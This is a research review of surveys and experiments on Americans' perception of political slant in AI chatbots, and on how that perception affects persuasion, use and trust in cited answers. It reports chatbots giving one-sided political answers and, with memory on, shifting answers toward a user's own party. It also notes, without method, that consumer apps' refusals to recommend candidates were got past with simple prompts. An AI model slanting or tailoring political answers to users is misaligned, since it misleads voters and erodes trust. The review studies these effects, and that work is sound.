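Americans in both parties tend to think chatbots lean left on contested issues, though Republicans see a stronger lean than Democrats do. DiGiuseppe and Robison showed that people find ChatGPT less persuasive when warned that it leans against their party, so perceived bias could make a chatbot less persuasive before anyone looks at its citations. But most of the evidence concerns questions of values, such as whether to abolish the death penalty, and people may react differently to official statistics.

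Critics use the word "bias" for several things that researchers measure separately. Perceived slant is the political lean readers see in an answer, whether or not the answer is accurate. Measured slant is a lean researchers score by a fixed rule, for example by checking which side's arguments an answer includes. A factual error is a false statement, whichever party it helps. Slant and factual errors can occur separately. For example, an answer that gives only the case against the death penalty could be slanted even if every detail is accurate.

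A current, representative poll of how many Republicans and how many Democrats call chatbots biased is hard to find. The closest is a March 2026 survey by the Polarization Research Lab at Dartmouth College. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) quotes the lab's director, Sean Westwood, as saying that "both Democrats and Republicans don't trust AI to be neutral", but gives no percentage for either party. AP-NORC found that few adults strongly trust AI search results about election outcomes, but this may be because of AI's mistakes rather than its politics. Experiments in which people judge real answers are more informative.

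### How Americans rated 24 models

Westwood published the largest of these experiments in 2025 with Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford University, as *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, on topics such as school vouchers, transgender rights and birthright citizenship, and asked 10,007 Americans to judge the answers (Harrison, 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*).

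In Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), respondents compared pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them. They said whether an answer was slanted and in which direction, and the researchers averaged these judgments into a score for each model. Respondents made 180,126 judgments, an average of 18 each. Hiding the models' names mattered because someone who knew that an answer came from Grok might have judged Elon Musk, whose company makes Grok, instead of the text.

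On 18 of the 30 questions, respondents saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. They saw one widely used model's answers as left-leaning on 24. Republicans saw a left-wing slant in all eight companies' models, and Democrats saw one in seven companies' models. Respondents rated OpenAI's models the most slanted, with a perceived lean about four times as strong as Google's. The average ratings for Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

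This result is hard to dismiss because both parties saw a left-wing lean. If only Republicans had seen one, the cause might have been their suspicion of technology companies, but Democrats had no such reason to see it. Respondents also did not call everything left-wing. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall repeated the exercise with models released by late summer 2025, and Hall reports in *AI’s Political Architecture* that respondents rated an answer about the death penalty from Amazon's Nova model as fairly right-leaning. In that round, Republicans again saw the most left-wing slant, but Democrats also saw it in three of the five major models.

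OpenAI responded to the original study by stressing openness about how it steers its models. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall told FOX Business that they understood companies were aiming for neutrality, but that they had measured what users perceive rather than what companies intend (*AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*). Such a score depends on the readers as well as the models, so readers with different politics, or the same readers ten years later, might put the neutral point somewhere else.

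### What a request for neutrality changed

To reduce the perceived slant, the researchers also added a short instruction asking the models to take a neutral stance, and showed respondents the new answers. On the death penalty, a Google model's answer now gave strong arguments for both sides and described the states as still divided. The neutral answers used words such as "balance", "complex" and "careful" more often. Respondents saw less slant in them and thought they were higher quality. The perceived slant fell most among Republicans, who also became modestly more interested in using the models in future.

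That last result was small and measured stated interest rather than actual use. Still, it suggests that some of the distrust comes from how models write, which developers can easily change. Hall also found that Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers they saw as unslanted, ahead of answers slanted towards their own party.

A neutral tone can do harm where the facts are clear. In February 2024, a user asked Google's Gemini whether Elon Musk tweeting memes or Hitler had been worse for society, and Gemini replied that this was for each person to decide. Google quickly fixed this. Similarly, a chatbot told to sound balanced could hedge about last month's unemployment rate, even though the figure is published.

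Westwood, Grimmer and Hall mostly studied topics that involve trade-offs between values, which facts can't settle, and they don't believe their respondents were treating objective information as slanted. So the study offers no direct evidence on whether Republicans would see a left-wing lean in a jobs figure or a certified vote count. Hall told Harrison that he and his colleagues planned to test questions with clear factual answers, and that people might hear bias in the tone of a chatbot that claims to give just the facts.

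### Approval from each side

Perceiving a slant in an answer is different from disliking it. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured approval directly in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*. They recruited 7,434 Americans through Prolific, an online service for finding research participants, and asked each about four of 20 divisive issues. For each issue, participants gave their own position, read one answer without knowing which model had produced it, and rated how much they approved of it. The researchers converted these ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

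| Answer | Approval on the conservative side | Approval on the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Llama Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT 5.4, told to argue the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT 5.4, told to argue the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
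| GPT 5.4, told to give both sides | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Liberals liked every chatbot's default answers more than conservatives did, except Grok's. But the lean was moderate. The gap between the two sides was 12 points for GPT's default answers, compared with 28 points for answers written to argue the liberal case. Conservatives also approved of every chatbot's default answers on balance. Grok's scores were even because liberals liked its answers much less than its rivals' answers, not because conservatives liked them more.

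When GPT gave a short paragraph to each side, conservative approval was 8 points higher than for its default answers, and liberal approval was 3 points lower. That result is good for a company that wants customers in both parties. Balanced answers worked less well on some issues. On abortion, conservatives' approval of the balanced answer was 26% lower than of an answer that took their side. One participant who read a balanced answer about school vouchers objected that there were not two sides to consider.

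Stray and colleagues also chose issues that depend on values. They wanted questions such as whether to tax carbon and avoided ones such as whether the climate is changing. Both large studies of ordinary readers therefore leave out questions that an official record can answer.

### The Washington Post's test

In June 2026, The Washington Post asked newer models the questions from Westwood's study. Schaul read the answers and recorded whether each one contained a left-leaning argument, a right-leaning argument or both. This is measured slant, because the score depends on the text rather than on how a sample of readers felt about it.

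The companies' models differed greatly. OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one answer. It endorsed replacing the electoral college with a popular vote, raising taxes on the wealthy and adopting single-payer health care. Google's Gemini presented both sides in more than 90% of its answers, even on whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources. Claude Opus 4.8 fell between the two, giving only left-leaning arguments in 43% of its answers and both sides in 57%, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Arya, which the right-wing social network Gab advertises as conservative, gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones.

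OpenAI and Google said they could not reproduce the results, and Anthropic said the test did not reflect how most people use Claude. Anthropic's objection is reasonable, because the Post limited answers to 30 words, which leaves little room for a second view. But Gemini presented both sides within that limit, so the word limit can't explain the whole difference between the companies. Chance doesn't seem to explain it either, because the Post asked every question five times and the shares of left- and right-leaning arguments stayed fairly stable.

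Presenting both sides isn't neutral in every sense. Ceren Budak, who studies technology and polarisation at the University of Michigan, told the Post that neutrality is only one of the values people care about. Many scholars argue that a middle position tends to favour whichever side is already stronger. A reader who thinks conquest deserves no defence could fairly call Gemini's answer the slanted one.

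### Forcing a choice

In October 2026, Convovo, a research and design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in 479 races for Congress and governor. It let both models search the web and told them to name one person without hedging. In the Taiwanese news report *AI也有政黨傾向？*, 林 (2026) calculated the results from Convovo's published data.

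| | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers (479 races, three times each) | 1,437 | 1,437 |
| Refusals | 313 | 375 |
| Named the Democrat | 1,082 | 86 |
| Named the Republican | 29 | 952 |
| Named someone else | 13 | 24 |

Among answers that named a major-party candidate, GPT chose the Democrat 97% of the time and Grok chose the Republican 92% of the time. As shares of all answers, including refusals, the figures are 75% for GPT and 66% for Grok, which are still lopsided. The IBTimes UK headline *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026) is therefore a little too strong. Bot Mutiny's *Grok Picked Republicans 92% of Time, OpenAI's GPT Picked Democrats 97%* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch story, adds that GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts and Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones.

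OpenAI objected that Convovo had used a developer interface and a prompt that explicitly demanded a recommendation, which doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. Convovo found that the consumer versions of ChatGPT and Grok refused to answer the question. The objection is strong against claims about what ordinary users see, and it also applies to the Post's test, which used developer interfaces. It is weaker for anyone building a new product. A civic group offering voters a chatbot based on official records would probably build it on a developer interface, and would have to check for these leanings itself. Parikh also said he later got past the consumer apps' refusals with simple prompts, and that their choices largely matched his earlier results.

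Web search seems to have greatly influenced Grok's answers. A Christian conservative voter guide appeared in the search results for 39% of them, and posts on X in 41%, alongside nonpartisan sites such as Ballotpedia. GPT relied heavily on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit. Parikh then turned search off for 30 races and gave the models the candidates' names. GPT still chose the Democrat in 24 races, while Grok refused in 27 and chose the Democrat in the other three. Parikh concluded that GPT's preference was built into the model, while Grok's came from its searches.

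That is plausible, but the evidence is incomplete. 林 points out that the test changed two things at once, because the original question had not listed the candidates. Every request to Grok also carried about 1,240 extra tokens (words or pieces of words) that Convovo had not written and could not read, and that may have contained instructions. If Parikh is right, retrieval can bring in a slant along with the facts, and a developer who wants to avoid this has to control which sources the model may use.

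Other tests placed Grok differently. In late summer 2025, Hall's respondents rated it the most left-leaning of the major models. In the Post's test, Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it gave purely left-leaning answers even more often than right-leaning ones. The tests used different versions of Grok and different tasks, such as discussing a policy or choosing a candidate. A single label such as "left-wing" or "right-wing" doesn't describe a model well, and a label from last year may no longer apply.

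### Slant and error

Two tests suggest that a company's chatbots can do well on accuracy and badly on political balance, or the reverse. ChatGPT made far fewer errors than Claude in the October 2026 audit of voting information, but OpenAI's model was much more one-sided than Claude in the Post's test four months earlier. The two tests covered different versions and questions.

Some studies count bias together with other faults. Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news, and Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported that 90% of the answers about elections failed on "accuracy, bias, or source selection". Nearly 36% of the election answers contained a factual error. Grok's rate was nearly 52%, according to News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026).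 When answers were biased, Grok's mostly favoured the right and those of the other three favoured the left.

Anchoring a chatbot to the right database mainly helps correct errors, such as a wrong deadline. It doesn't determine how much space each side of an argument should get. There is some evidence, though, that people find a chatbot fair when it draws on a fixed body of neutral information. Stanford's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes an AI voter guide that uses data from Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan election encyclopedia. Researchers tested it with 2,474 voters in California and Texas during the 2024 campaign, and those who used it rated it accurate, trustworthy and unbiased. Because Ballotpedia is a private organisation, this result is encouraging for anchoring to reference material in general, but only indirectly for official records.

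### Two users, two answers

All these tests assume that everyone who asks a question gets much the same reply, but ChatGPT can remember earlier conversations and adapt to them. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports early results from Princeton University researchers who examined this effect in the last days before the 2026 midterms.

One study recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension sent questions through each person's account, twice with memory on and twice with memory off. The questions covered candidates' positions, the administration's record, local election news and how to vote. Two AI models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). Neither model was told which answers had used memory.

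ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice, so the researchers had to separate the effect of memory from ordinary variation:

effect of memory = average difference between answers with and without memory − average difference between answers in the same setting

The result was 0.12 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the ratings vary), or about a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale. With memory on, answers also moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. If the answers given to Democrats and Republicans each moved by that much, memory would push them apart by about 0.2 standard deviations, or a sixth of a point. Few people would notice a difference that small in a single answer.

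Averages can hide larger shifts in individual answers. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 with memory off. With memory on, the answer recommended the Democratic candidate and was rated −3. ChatGPT endorsed a candidate in only two of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, both times with memory on.

The Princeton figures are preliminary, and they measure slant without ratings from human readers. That matters because Hall found that AI models' ratings of political bias often differ from Americans' ratings. The answers given with memory off may also have been partly personalised, since a model can often still see a user's name and approximate location. This could have made the effect of personalisation look smaller than it is. MIT researchers studying the same problem said in Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can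 Vary by User* that it was too early for firm conclusions about systematic bias.

Personalisation makes evidence on perceived slant harder to interpret. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall showed Republicans and Democrats the same text and compared their reactions. In everyday use, a Republican and a Democrat who both find ChatGPT fair may have read different answers, and each might reject the answer the other saw.

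Citing official records would not necessarily prevent this. The Princeton researchers found no substantial difference in tone or sources between answers with and without memory, although *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Tameez, 2026) quotes their finding that the personalised answers cited government websites slightly less often. The slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised. A chatbot asked in December 2026 how unemployment had changed under Trump could tell a Democrat that it rose during 2025 and a Republican that it fell in the year to November 2026. Both answers would be correct and could link to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

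## Does perceived bias reduce use of chatbots or belief in them?

Telling Americans that a chatbot is biased against their party makes it less persuasive, but it still has most of its effect on their beliefs. It is much less clear whether perceived bias makes people use chatbots less. Republicans see a stronger left-wing lean in chatbots than Democrats do, but the two groups use them about equally often. No study appears to have shown that perceived bias lowers actual use over time.

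### A warning before the conversation

The best evidence on belief comes from an experiment that DiGiuseppe and Robison, political scientists at Leiden University, ran with 2,144 Americans in December 2025 and January 2026. They chose at random who would see a warning, so they could measure its effect. Goel and colleagues had earlier compared people who thought AI was neutral with people who didn't, but those groups could have differed in many other ways.

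1. Participants chose between two opposing statements on each of six economic questions. One statement gave the usual view among academic economists. The other was a common misconception, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that an immigrant who takes a job leaves one less for a US citizen.
2. They rated their agreement with each statement they had chosen from 0 to 4. The researchers then picked one misconception that the participant held at least moderately.
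3. Each participant saw one of four screens, which are described below.
4. The participant discussed the misconception with ChatGPT (running GPT-4.1) for three rounds. The researchers had told the model to argue for the economists' view as persuasively as it could without inventing evidence.
5. The participant answered the original question again.

The first screen had no information about bias. The second gave a general warning that AI systems can't be perfectly neutral. On the third, a light partisan warning, Republicans read that ChatGPT had learned from a lot of left-leaning material, and Democrats read the same about right-leaning material.

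The fourth screen, the strong warning, added facts about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Republicans read that he had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler and had given $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden. Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund. Each group also saw a photo of Altman with a leading politician from the other party.

| Screen | Average fall in agreement with the misconception (points out of 4) | Persuasion lost | 95% confidence interval |
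|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 1.20 | – | – |
| Light partisan warning | 0.93 | 23% | 9% to 35% |
| Strong partisan warning | 0.86 | 28% | 16% to 40% |

Even after the strong warning, ChatGPT kept 72% of its persuasive effect, and the lower end of the confidence interval was 60%. The facts about Altman seem to have added little, since the two partisan warnings had such similar results.

The drop in persuasion looks somewhat larger if we count only people who changed their minds completely. Without a warning, 34.4% of participants gave up the misconception entirely or switched to the economists' statement. After the strong warning, 22.1% did, about a third fewer.

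The general warning had no detectable effect on persuasion. It advised people to treat the chatbot's answers as "helpful tools rather than definitive sources of truth", much like the disclaimers on many AI products. So people seem to have reacted to the suggestion that ChatGPT favoured their opponents, not just to a reminder that it could be wrong.

Perceived bias could matter more than the 28% suggests, for two reasons. First, this figure is an average over everyone who saw the strong warning, including people who didn't believe it and people who already thought ChatGPT was biased against them. The effect on those whose view of ChatGPT changed may have been larger.

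The second is that every group talked to ChatGPT. DiGiuseppe and Robison chose people because they had just expressed a misconception, and some would probably have expressed it less strongly the second time even without a conversation. If this accounted for 0.30 of the 1.20 points, ChatGPT's own effect would be 0.90 points without a warning and 0.56 after the strong one. The strong warning would then have reduced the effect by 38%, leaving most of it in place.

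### More argument, not less attention

DiGiuseppe and Robison used the transcripts to check whether people who distrust a chatbot skim its answers or give up on the conversation. They had another AI model compare pairs of conversations and judge which participant was more argumentative and, separately, which was more dismissive. Each transcript went through about 30 comparisons on each measure.

Participants who saw the strong warning wrote more and argued more than those who saw none, but they weren't clearly more dismissive. DiGiuseppe and Robison think this fits motivated reasoning. That is plausible, though a person with no party loyalty might also question a source more closely after learning it could be slanted.

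Either way, the participants stayed in the conversation long enough for ChatGPT to answer their objections. But they were in a paid study, and someone at home could close the app.

The partisan warnings made both Republicans and Democrats more likely to think that ChatGPT was biased against their party. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think this without a warning, but the difference was no longer statistically significant among participants who saw one. The loss of persuasion was somewhat larger among Democrats, though chance could easily explain that difference (p = 0.40). This isn't strong evidence that the parties respond equally, because DiGiuseppe and Robison designed the experiment to detect a loss of about a quarter across whole groups and could have missed a moderate difference between Republicans and Democrats.

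There was also no sign that the warnings had a larger effect on strong partisans, people who intensely disliked the other party, or people who said they knew little about the topic. The warnings weakened persuasion whether or not the misconception suited the participant's own party.

The study is a limited guide to answers that cite official records, because ChatGPT was arguing a position on economics and could choose its own evidence. A chatbot that reports the unemployment rate and links to the Bureau of Labor Statistics gives people less to dispute. Researchers could test whether a citation reduces the warning's effect by adding one to the answers shown to half of the warned participants.

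### Trust and willingness to return

After the conversation, DiGiuseppe and Robison asked participants how likely they were to use ChatGPT again to challenge their opinions, which is the study's closest measure of chatbot use. They also asked how much participants trusted chatbots to give them reliable information. The table shows how much lower the answers were after the strong warning than after no warning, in standard deviations (*d*).

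| Question | Effect of the strong warning (*d*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| How persuasive was ChatGPT? | −0.31 | −0.42 to −0.21 |
| Should politicians use AI to learn about policy? | −0.24 | −0.35 to −0.13 |
| Will you use ChatGPT to challenge your views again? | −0.20 | −0.31 to −0.10 |
| Do you trust chatbots to be reliable? | −0.10 | −0.17 to −0.04 |

A *d* of −0.20 is small. If the answers followed a bell curve, the average person who saw the strong warning would be about as willing to return as someone at the 42nd percentile of those who saw none, and about as trusting of chatbots as someone at the 46th.

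DiGiuseppe and Robison assigned the warning at random, so we can conclude that it caused these drops. But they measured intentions minutes after raising the subject of bias, and didn't check whether anyone used ChatGPT less the following week. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall found that instructing AI models to be neutral made Republicans modestly more interested in using them, but they didn't measure use either. Both experiments suggest that perceived slant affects whether people want to use a chatbot.

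Even a modest loss of users would add to the loss of persuasion. Suppose that a warning reduced a chatbot's effect on its users by 28% and also led one user in ten to leave. If those who left were as persuadable as those who stayed, the total effect on beliefs would fall by about 35%:

1 − (0.72 × 0.90) = 0.35

### Republicans ask Grok, Democrats ask Perplexity

Better evidence about real behaviour comes from X, where users can tag a chatbot in a public reply and ask whether a post is true. For *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) collected 1,671,841 such requests in English, sent to the chatbots Grok and Perplexity from February to September 2025. Most were about politics, economics and current events.

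Users who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the opposite was true of Perplexity. X's mix of users can't explain this difference, because both chatbots were available on X. Grok's connection to Elon Musk, who owns X and has campaigned against "woke" AI, is a likely reason, but Renault and colleagues observed who used each chatbot but not their reasons. Grok is also part of X, so people who spend more time there may know it better.

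Accuracy doesn't seem to explain the choice. In a sample of 100 posts, Grok agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%. Both rates were not far below the 64.0% at which the fact-checkers agreed with one another.

The choice of chatbot can still affect what a person learns. When both chatbots rated the same post, their verdicts matched only 52.6% of the time. In 13.6% of cases, one rated the claim true and the other rated it false. If Republicans keep asking one chatbot and Democrats the other, they will sometimes get opposite answers about the same claim.

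The requests also suggest that some people who distrust fact-checkers may still want corrections. Users from both parties were more likely to request checks on posts by Republicans, and both chatbots were more likely to rate those posts inaccurate. Republicans were often asking about their own side's claims, though perhaps partly because they see more of those posts. Indicator's *Grok is this true?* notes that some requests are jokes, but that many people still seem to want automated fact-checking.

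Grok may have replaced some corrections written by people. Indicator describes a study by Zhou and Hou, who used three months of data from before Grok's launch on X to estimate participation in Community Notes without Grok. In the three months after the launch, the numbers of note requests, contributors, new notes and ratings were all lower than estimated. So people quickly took up an AI fact-checker even though its owner is a prominent partisan.

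In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues also found that AI fact-checks changed beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. Republicans and Democrats responded differently when they knew that a fact-check came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity.

A chatbot's name can therefore have much the same effect as one of DiGiuseppe and Robison's warnings. Their participants had to read a paragraph about ChatGPT's supposed bias, but many Americans already associate Grok with Musk. Even if two chatbots could anchor their answers to the same official figure, one party might still accept it more readily from one of them. The Perplexity result is more encouraging because it shows that a named chatbot doesn't always divide people by party.

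A general belief that AI leans left doesn't seem to stop Republicans from accepting its corrections, since AI labels did better than independent fact-checkers' labels in Hegemann's experiment.

### Do Republicans and Democrats use chatbots equally?

Republicans use chatbots about as much as Democrats do. If perceived slant kept many people away, Republicans should use them less. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent survey, which Pew Research Center conducted among 5,119 adults in February. It found that 49% of Republicans and 50% of Democrats use chatbots, counting independents who lean towards each party. The margin of error on the gap is about 3 points, so the parties could differ slightly. Use varies far more by age, from 66% among adults under 30 to 23% among those aged 65 and over.

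Most chatbot use has nothing to do with politics, however, so someone who thinks ChatGPT is left-wing may still ask it for a recipe. *Where Americans Get and Trust Political Information* (Shin, 2026) reports a more relevant survey. In October 2025, the Weidenbaum Center at Washington University in St. Louis asked 2,954 adults whether they had got political information from a chatbot in the past week. Republicans were slightly more likely than Democrats to say they had.

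Two polls in spring 2026 asked about chatbots and elections. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) asked 1,000 adults how comfortable they would be using a chatbot to help choose a candidate. In *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai, 2026), the polling firm Change Research asked 1,892 registered voters how likely they were to use one to learn about candidates.

| Source | Measure | Republicans | Democrats | Independents |
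|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues | Use chatbots at all | 49% | 50% | counted with the parties |
| Shin | Got political information from one in the past week | 22% | 19% | 20% |
| Verasight | Not comfortable using one to choose a candidate | 59% | 63% | 67% |
| caucusai | Very unlikely to use one to learn about candidates | 54% | 60% | 68% |

The first two rows show what people say they do, and the last two measure attitudes and intentions. Republicans don't appear to avoid chatbots more than Democrats do in any of the rows. If anything, Republicans were slightly more open to using them for politics, though chance could explain some of these small differences. Independents were the most reluctant in both election polls. They also had the least trust in federal statistics, so an official citation may do little to persuade them.

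Political use is low in every group. In Verasight's poll, 56% of adults said they never used chatbots to learn about politics, and 24% said they used them to check something they had seen or heard. AP-NORC found that the share of adults who use chatbots for news rose from 6% in 2024 to 11% in 2026, even though concern about AI spreading misinformation remained high.

Shin's figures probably overstate how many people deliberately ask chatbots about politics. Only a third of those who got political information from a chatbot said they had used one to look for it, or about 7% of all adults. The rest may have come across it while doing something else.

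### What equal use does and doesn't prove

These surveys are correlational, so they can't show that perceived bias has no effect. Perceived bias might keep some Republicans from using chatbots while a different worry, such as job losses, deters a similar number of Democrats. The two parties would then report equal use even though perceived bias had reduced use among Republicans.

Differences in education and work can also hide an effect. *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026) used Gallup surveys of 17,369 American workers. At the end of 2025, 27.8% of Democrats and 22.5% of Republicans said they used AI at work at least a few times a week. A reader might conclude from this gap that Republicans avoid AI because they see it as left-wing.

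Across 2024 and 2025, Democrats were 4.8 percentage points more likely than Republicans to use AI often, but they are also more likely to have degrees and to work in jobs where AI is useful. After Bloom and Makridis adjusted for education and basic demographics, the gap fell to 0.8 points and was not statistically significant. When they also adjusted for occupation and industry, Democrats were 2.1 points *less* likely to use AI often. Republicans therefore don't seem to be avoiding AI more than Democrats in similar jobs, although employers may decide which tools workers use.

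In its survey, Pew asked people who don't use chatbots about five possible reasons. Six in ten said lack of interest was a major reason, and many worried about privacy or accuracy. Political bias wasn't one of the five, so the survey doesn't measure how many people avoid chatbots because of it. Some of those who worried about accuracy may have had bias in mind.

Trust is also a poor predictor of whether people use a source. Shin found that only about one in ten people in each party trusted political information from chatbots at least most of the time. A larger share of Republicans had used a chatbot for political information in the past week. Similarly, about a quarter of Republicans trusted newspapers, television and radio for political information, but 73% had used them in the past week. People who have complained about media bias for decades still watch the news, so they might well keep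 using a chatbot they consider slanted.

Voters may see AI answers without choosing to use a chatbot. In Change Research's poll, only 15% of voters said they were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, but 62% said they were likely to use Google Search, which often puts an AI summary above its results. Pew found that six in ten adults read such summaries. Perceived bias can't reduce use much when the answer appears without a request, but it could still make readers less likely to believe the answer.

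### Democrats now trust AI companies less

Republicans see more left-wing slant in chatbots than Democrats do, but they think better of the companies that make them. In the Axios Harris Poll 100, an annual ranking of well-known companies by reputation, OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher by May 2026 (Axios, 2026). The gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta, X and other companies connected with AI.

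Pew's results are consistent with this. In February 2026, 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans weren't confident that American companies would develop AI responsibly. Two years earlier, the parties did not differ meaningfully.

Republicans now think better of OpenAI than Democrats do, even though its models had the strongest perceived left-wing slant in Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's experiment. The most likely explanation is that people judge a company and its answers by different standards. A Democrat could find ChatGPT's answers on health care fair and still dislike OpenAI because of its effect on jobs or its dealings with Trump.

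Axios suggests that Trump's enthusiasm for AI may have reassured Republicans, and that younger people, who lean Democratic, worry more about jobs. In the Harris poll, 40% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans expected AI to harm their career opportunities and wages. John Gerzema, chief executive of The Harris Poll, said that AI companies other than Anthropic had "all shifted to the right".

Anthropic had angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against using its technology for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. But its score in the poll differed by only 1 point between Republicans and Democrats, and it ranked 15th overall, compared with 68th for OpenAI. Evidently, an open dispute with a Republican administration doesn't always give a company a partisan reputation. However, the poll measured opinions of companies rather than chatbots, and most Americans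 have never used Anthropic's chatbot.

General distrust of AI may also affect Democrats' trust in its political answers. *Trust in ChatGPT for political information consumption* (Chen, Deng and Ahmed, 2026) found that people who saw AI models as a threat trusted ChatGPT less for political information, and that this link was stronger among liberals than conservatives. People who used ChatGPT more often also trusted it more, but the study is correlational, so it is unclear whether trust leads people to use ChatGPT or using it builds trust.

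A developer who wants both parties' trust might reassure Republicans by making answers less slanted, but that wouldn't address Democrats' objections to the company. Linking to a federal agency wouldn't address those objections either, especially now that Democrats trust those agencies less as well.

### Does perceived bias reduce use over time?

There is little sign so far that perceived bias has reduced AI use. Between spring 2024 and the end of 2025, the share of Republicans who used AI at work at least a few times a week rose from 9.6% to 22.5%. Among Democrats, it rose from 13.2% to 27.8%. Use more than doubled in both parties while politicians were attacking chatbots as biased. It might have grown even faster without those attacks, but we can't tell from these figures because Bloom and Makridis didn't ask workers whether they thought AI was biased.

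Perceived bias could become more important as chatbots are drawn further into party politics. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's study, most people who weren't shown a warning didn't yet have strong opinions about ChatGPT's politics. Pressure will come from the left as well as the right. DiGiuseppe and Robison point to "QuitGPT", a campaign among left-wing organisers that urges people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions, and they link it to political donations by AI companies and their executives. The campaign could reduce actual use, but its existence doesn't show that it has.

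An experiment could settle the question. Researchers would recruit regular chatbot users, show a random half of them evidence that their chatbot leans against their party, and record everyone's use for several months with their permission. They would need to record use of every chatbot, because the requests on X suggest that people who object to one chatbot's politics may switch to another. Total use would then stay the same, but Republicans and Democrats would increasingly get their answers from different systems.

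## Does it matter which sources an AI answer cites?

Citations make people trust AI answers slightly more, but readers seldom check them. The choice of source seems to matter less than you would expect from how much partisans say they distrust some sources. In two American experiments, chatbots that cited mostly left-leaning or mostly right-leaning outlets changed minds on both sides. But nobody seems to have tested directly whether citing a government agency makes an AI answer more convincing to Republicans, Democrats or both.

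### Do citations raise trust at all?

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports the simplest test. In March 2024, 303 people recruited online each typed in ten questions of their own, and ChatGPT answered in up to three sentences. The researchers randomly assigned each person to get answers with no citations, one or five. Some people got irrelevant citations taken from answers to other participants' questions. Everyone rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

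Answers without citations averaged 7.73, answers with one citation 8.10, and answers with five 8.17. The difference between one and five could easily be due to chance, so a single citation seems to account for most of the increase.

Ding and colleagues conclude that even irrelevant citations raise trust, but their figures only weakly support this. After they adjusted for demographics, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points compared with no citation. Irrelevant citations scored 0.27 points lower than relevant ones, a gain of about 0.13 over no citation. Only 87 people saw irrelevant citations, so chance could explain a gain that small. The analysis also treated each person's ten ratings as if they came from ten different people, which makes every result look more certain than it is.

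Participants checked the citations on only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, and checking meant moving the mouse over a number to see the web address. They trusted the answers they checked less than the ones they didn't, but people may check the answers they already doubt, so this doesn't show that checking lowers trust. When they checked an irrelevant citation, their average rating was 7.55, which was not statistically different from the rating for answers with no citation. But they didn't become more suspicious of the chatbot's later answers.

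Liberals were more likely than conservatives to check. A link to an official record reassures only people who look at it, and they may not be evenly divided between the parties.

A much larger experiment found a smaller benefit. In *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025), 4,927 American adults rated Google's AI-written answers to nine questions, including whether gun control reduces crime and how often adults need vaccines. Adding links raised trust by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale. The increase is unlikely to be due to chance, but few people would notice it.

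Li and Aral also replaced one link in some answers with a broken or irrelevant one, and found no detectable loss of trust. The remaining links may have reassured people, so an answer with only bad links might not be trusted as much. But links also increased trust in an answer where Google itself had made a mistake. Its answer about how governments fight inflation included policies for fighting deflation, and cited an article about deflation.

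Links raised trust in answers about inflation policy, police oversight and jobs lost to AI. They had no detectable effect on trust in answers about gun control, immigration, taxes, health care, vaccine schedules or climate change. People may have firmer opinions on most of those subjects, which would make a citation less likely to change their trust in an answer. However, an effect this small is easy to miss when researchers look at one topic at a time.

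Republicans trusted AI search more than Democrats did, but links raised trust more among Democrats. Joe Biden was in office, so this gives some support to the prediction that official citations appeal more to the president's party. The support is weak because Li and Aral didn't compare government links with other links, and only about 210 of the people who saw links leaned Republican.

### A citation or a correct answer?

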